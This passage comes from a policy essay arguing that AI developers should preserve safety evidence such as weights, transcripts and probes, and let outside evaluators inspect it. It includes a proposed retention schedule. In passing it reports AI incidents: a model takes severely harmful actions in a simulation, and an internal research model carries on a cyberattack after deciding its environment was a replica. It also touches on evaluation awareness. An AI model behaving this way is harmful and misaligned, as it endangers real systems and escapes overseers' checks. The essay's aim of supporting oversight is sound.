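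Developers use old models as evidence about new ones, so safety evidence about a model can still matter after it is retired. In its August report, Anthropic claims that experience with its earlier models makes severe hidden misalignment unlikely in the current ones. When Anthropic recreated part of one incident in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models. Anthropic couldn't have measured that improvement without Mythos 5. Opponents of a duty to keep safety evidence can reasonably say that old models soon lose their relevance, because most users move on within a year or two and a fault in a retired model can no longer hurt them. That loss of relevance is a good reason to limit how long the duty lasts.

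### What nobody can recreate, and the risks of keeping it

The runs behind the security incidents each lasted between about 10 and 34 hours and involved live websites. Giving the same model the same prompt today would produce a different run, and the internet has changed since then, so nobody can recreate those transcripts. Nobody can recreate a deleted checkpoint or SAE either. A duty to keep evidence needn't cover most activations, because researchers can recompute them from the weights and tokens.

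The weights are the hardest part of the archive to replace and the most dangerous to keep. If, for illustration, a stored model had a 0.5% chance of being stolen each year, the chance over ten years would be 1 − 0.995¹⁰, or about 4.9%. For a model that could help somebody build a biological weapon, that risk would be far too high to accept in order to settle a dispute about a probe.

The added risk of theft is much smaller for most models. A thief would usually want the newest model, and anyone can soon download something as capable as a retired one. The developer can also keep old weights offline and encrypted, with the key split between several parties. These points don't hold for a model whose dangerous abilities remain rare, so the law should let its developer delete the weights after outside investigators have examined them and saved the activations from the safety tests.

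Transcripts raise a different problem because they can contain personal data. A duty to keep every customer's conversations would do the same harm as the court order that stopped ChatGPT users from permanently deleting their chats. A safety archive needs much less. The transcripts that Anthropic searched came largely from testing and training, and a duty could exclude customers' conversations unless they were connected with a serious incident. Test transcripts can still involve real people, as the Philadelphia case shows, so access to them should be restricted.

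### Whether developers would do this anyway

A developer pays to store and protect old evidence and suffers if a recheck goes badly, while most of the benefit goes to other people. There is therefore good reason to expect companies to keep too little evidence.

Anthropic is a partial counterexample. It has promised to keep its models' weights, it still had the January transcripts in August, and it published incidents that outsiders might never have discovered. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, credits the company with disclosing much more than it had to. No other large developer of closed models seems to have made a similar promise about weights.

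Companies have stronger reasons not to share evidence. METR had extensive access to private data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That may be a good reason to redact it. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and list the important evidence it wasn't allowed to discuss. But much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and readers can't judge whether METR chose the right one.

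Redaction does less harm if the company keeps the evidence, because trade secrets go out of date and an archive could release the redacted material a few years later. If the company deletes the evidence, nobody will be able to check METR's conclusions.

Outsiders also depend on the company for access. Anthropic had the right to veto the October review or redact any part of it, but did neither. On October 15 it announced that six METR staff would get almost the same access as its own risk team, and that it would have no veto over what they published about risk (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had proposed in September that every leading AI company give outside evaluators this kind of access.

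Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not, because it has too few staff and is too close to Anthropic socially, and because Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it grants. METR's published criticisms suggest that it is more independent than Gyges allows. But Gyges is right about revocation, and the problem is especially serious for an archive, because someone who wants to check a finding in 2035 will depend on whoever runs the company then.

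A duty to keep evidence could also backfire. A company might look for fewer worrying results if it had to keep them all where regulators and people suing it could find them. This would be a serious problem if the duty applied only to findings, because a company could avoid the duty by finding nothing. A better duty would apply to models and test runs, so that the company had to keep the same files whether the model passed or failed, and even if nobody had analysed the results. The law could also reduce penalties for mistakes that a company finds and promptly reports. Companies might still run fewer tests, so a duty to keep evidence works best alongside a duty to test, like the one the EU's Code of Practice places on its signatories.

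The argument therefore supports requiring developers to keep safety evidence that nobody can recreate, for a limited time, and to let a few qualified outsiders inspect it, but it doesn't support making them publish everything they keep.

### Four ways to create a duty

| Design | What triggers it | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary commitment | The company's own promise | Can start immediately | The company can change its mind |
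| Condition of publishing a safety claim | A public claim that relies on evidence | Asks most of those who claim most | A company can avoid it by saying less |
| Condition of release | Offering a model to the public | Companies badly want to release models | Doesn't cover models used only internally |
| General statutory duty | Developing or using an advanced model | Covers internal models and continues after retirement | Slow to pass and hard to adjust |

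A company could make a voluntary promise harder to break by putting it in a document that the state can enforce. Anthropic, for example, could add its promise to preserve weights to its Frontier Compliance Framework, which it uses to comply with California's SB 53 and other laws.

Biology journals require authors to deposit their data as a condition of publication, and this has worked well. AI research has few such requirements so far. Michaelov and colleagues knew of no conference or journal with a policy on studying closed models, apart from one review system's advice that reviewers shouldn't demand comparisons with them. They offer a checklist for authors and reviewers, and a conference could add questions about where the evidence is and how long it will stay there. Such conditions are harder to apply to claims that companies publish on their own websites. But US advertisers already need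 a reasonable basis for factual claims, and a regulator could require AI companies to keep the evidence for their safety claims. Companies might respond by publishing less, although California and New York already require large developers to publish some information about risk.

Making archiving a condition of release would be more powerful, and the EU could do this fairly easily. Companies that sign the safety chapter of the Code already send the AI Office a report before releasing a model, and they could use it to confirm that they have archived the weights and test data. But a check at release comes too late to protect evidence about internal models. In July 2026, Anthropic's most capable model was available only inside the company, and one of the four security incidents involved an internal research model.

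Only a general statutory duty would cover these cases, and it could be a heavy burden on small developers. Storage is cheap, but the staff time needed to run an archive could be a serious expense for a company with five employees. The law could exempt small developers from most of the duty and let them use public archives for the rest. In the US, a federal law could also override a state's retention rule. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, discusses a leaked draft of a federal bill by Anthropic, and thinks it would have overridden so much state law that it wasn't clearly better than no bill.

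The most promising approach is to require large developers by law to keep safety evidence for both released and internal models, and to require everyone else to keep it as a condition of publication.

### A graded schedule

The following schedule is an illustration based on these arguments. No law or company uses it, and the periods could change with better data on how long it takes to discover problems.

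| Trigger | What to keep | How long | Who keeps it | Who may inspect it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone publishes a safety finding | Input and output tokens, labels, scores, code, probe or SAE, threshold, hash of the weights | 10 years from publication | A public archive, with a sealed section for secret or dangerous items | Anyone; approved researchers for sealed items |
| A large developer releases a model or starts relying on it internally | Exact weights, checkpoints used in findings, tools, safety-test transcripts, unredacted reports | Until retirement plus 5 years; 10 years from release for downloadable models | The developer, with an encrypted second copy in escrow for closed models | Regulators and appointed evaluators; researchers through a sandbox |
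| A large developer's model works as an agent in tests or inside the company | Token logs, monitoring scores, and the checkpoint that produced them | 2 years | The developer, or the outside evaluator that ran the test | Regulators and appointed evaluators |
| A serious incident or formal dispute occurs | Everything relevant from the rows above, plus activations | Until the investigation ends, plus 5 years | The developer and an independent custodian | Investigators |
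| A regulator judges a model's weights too dangerous to keep | Transcripts, activations from safety tests, hash of the weights | 10 years; the developer may delete the weights after an outside examination | A government institute, offline | Investigators with security clearance |

Several parts of the table have precedents. New York's first RAISE Act also counted five years from the end of deployment. The ten-year periods match the Code's rule for documentation, and the Code also uses five years for serious incidents. The idea of giving outside evaluators continuing access comes from Amodei's proposal. The last row resembles the compromise that one of Haggstrom's readers suggested.

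The two-year period for logs is based on the eleven-month classifier gap, roughly doubled to allow for problems that take longer to notice and for the time an investigation takes. Logs are much more likely than weights to contain private information, so the case for deleting them early is stronger.

Small developers would have to meet only the requirements in the first row unless they had a serious incident. The law could define a large developer by how much it spends on AI rather than by the computing used to train any one model.

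A regulator would also need to check that companies were complying. It could regularly ask them to prove that the stored files still exist. Each year, it could also choose one published finding at random for an outside team to repeat. A failed repeat would reveal a missing tokenizer or an unreadable file while the people who could fix the problem still worked at the company.

### The schedule applied to three models

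Meta released Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, in December 2024, so Meta would have to keep the exact weights and its own safety-test transcripts until December 2034. A public archive could hold a second copy, and escrow would be unnecessary. The researchers who built the deception probe would deposit their package separately and keep it available until 2035.

The schedule works less well for harm caused by a downloaded copy of a model. Meta has no logs of what other people do with Llama, so investigators would need the records of whoever was running it. A company that rents out access to open models should therefore have the same duty as a developer to preserve evidence after a serious incident.

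For Claude Sonnet 4.5, a closed public model, the five years would start when the last cloud platform stopped offering it, so Anthropic would have to keep it until at least the end of November 2031. Anthropic would also have to keep the earlier checkpoint, the SAE, the fourteen directions and the 100 test scenarios from the model's audit. It has already promised to keep the weights for longer, so the schedule would mainly add the tools and the right to inspect them. In 2029, a researcher who doubted the results on evaluation awareness could send a script to the sandbox to turn down feature 462980, then count the misaligned actions.

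The record of the published finding would last until September 2035. If Anthropic decides to delete the weights before then, it should first save the activations from the safety tests.

One of the security incidents involved a research model that Anthropic used only internally. The model tested whether the internet it could reach was real and wrongly concluded that it was a replica. It stopped its attack once it realised the mistake. But when Anthropic reran the model from points in the transcript, it usually continued the attack, so the good outcome may have been luck. Outsiders cannot check this because they have never had access to the model.

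Under the schedule, Anthropic's duty would begin when its staff started relying on the model. It would have to register that date with the regulator, and later the date they stopped, because outsiders couldn't otherwise know when the five years began. Because of the incident, it would also have to preserve the checkpoint, transcripts and activations. METR or a government institute could then repeat the reruns on Anthropic's premises, while the public would see only the hash of the weights and the investigators' conclusions.

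The January incident is the hardest case. It involved an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6, not the released version, so a duty that began at release might not have covered it. Anthropic found the transcript in August, and a routine clean-up could easily have removed the checkpoint by then. Anthropic hasn't studied this incident as closely as the others, partly because the checkpoint is an early version of an older model. The two-year rule would protect the checkpoint until January 2028. Because the incident was serious, Anthropic would then have to keep it for five years after the investigation ended.
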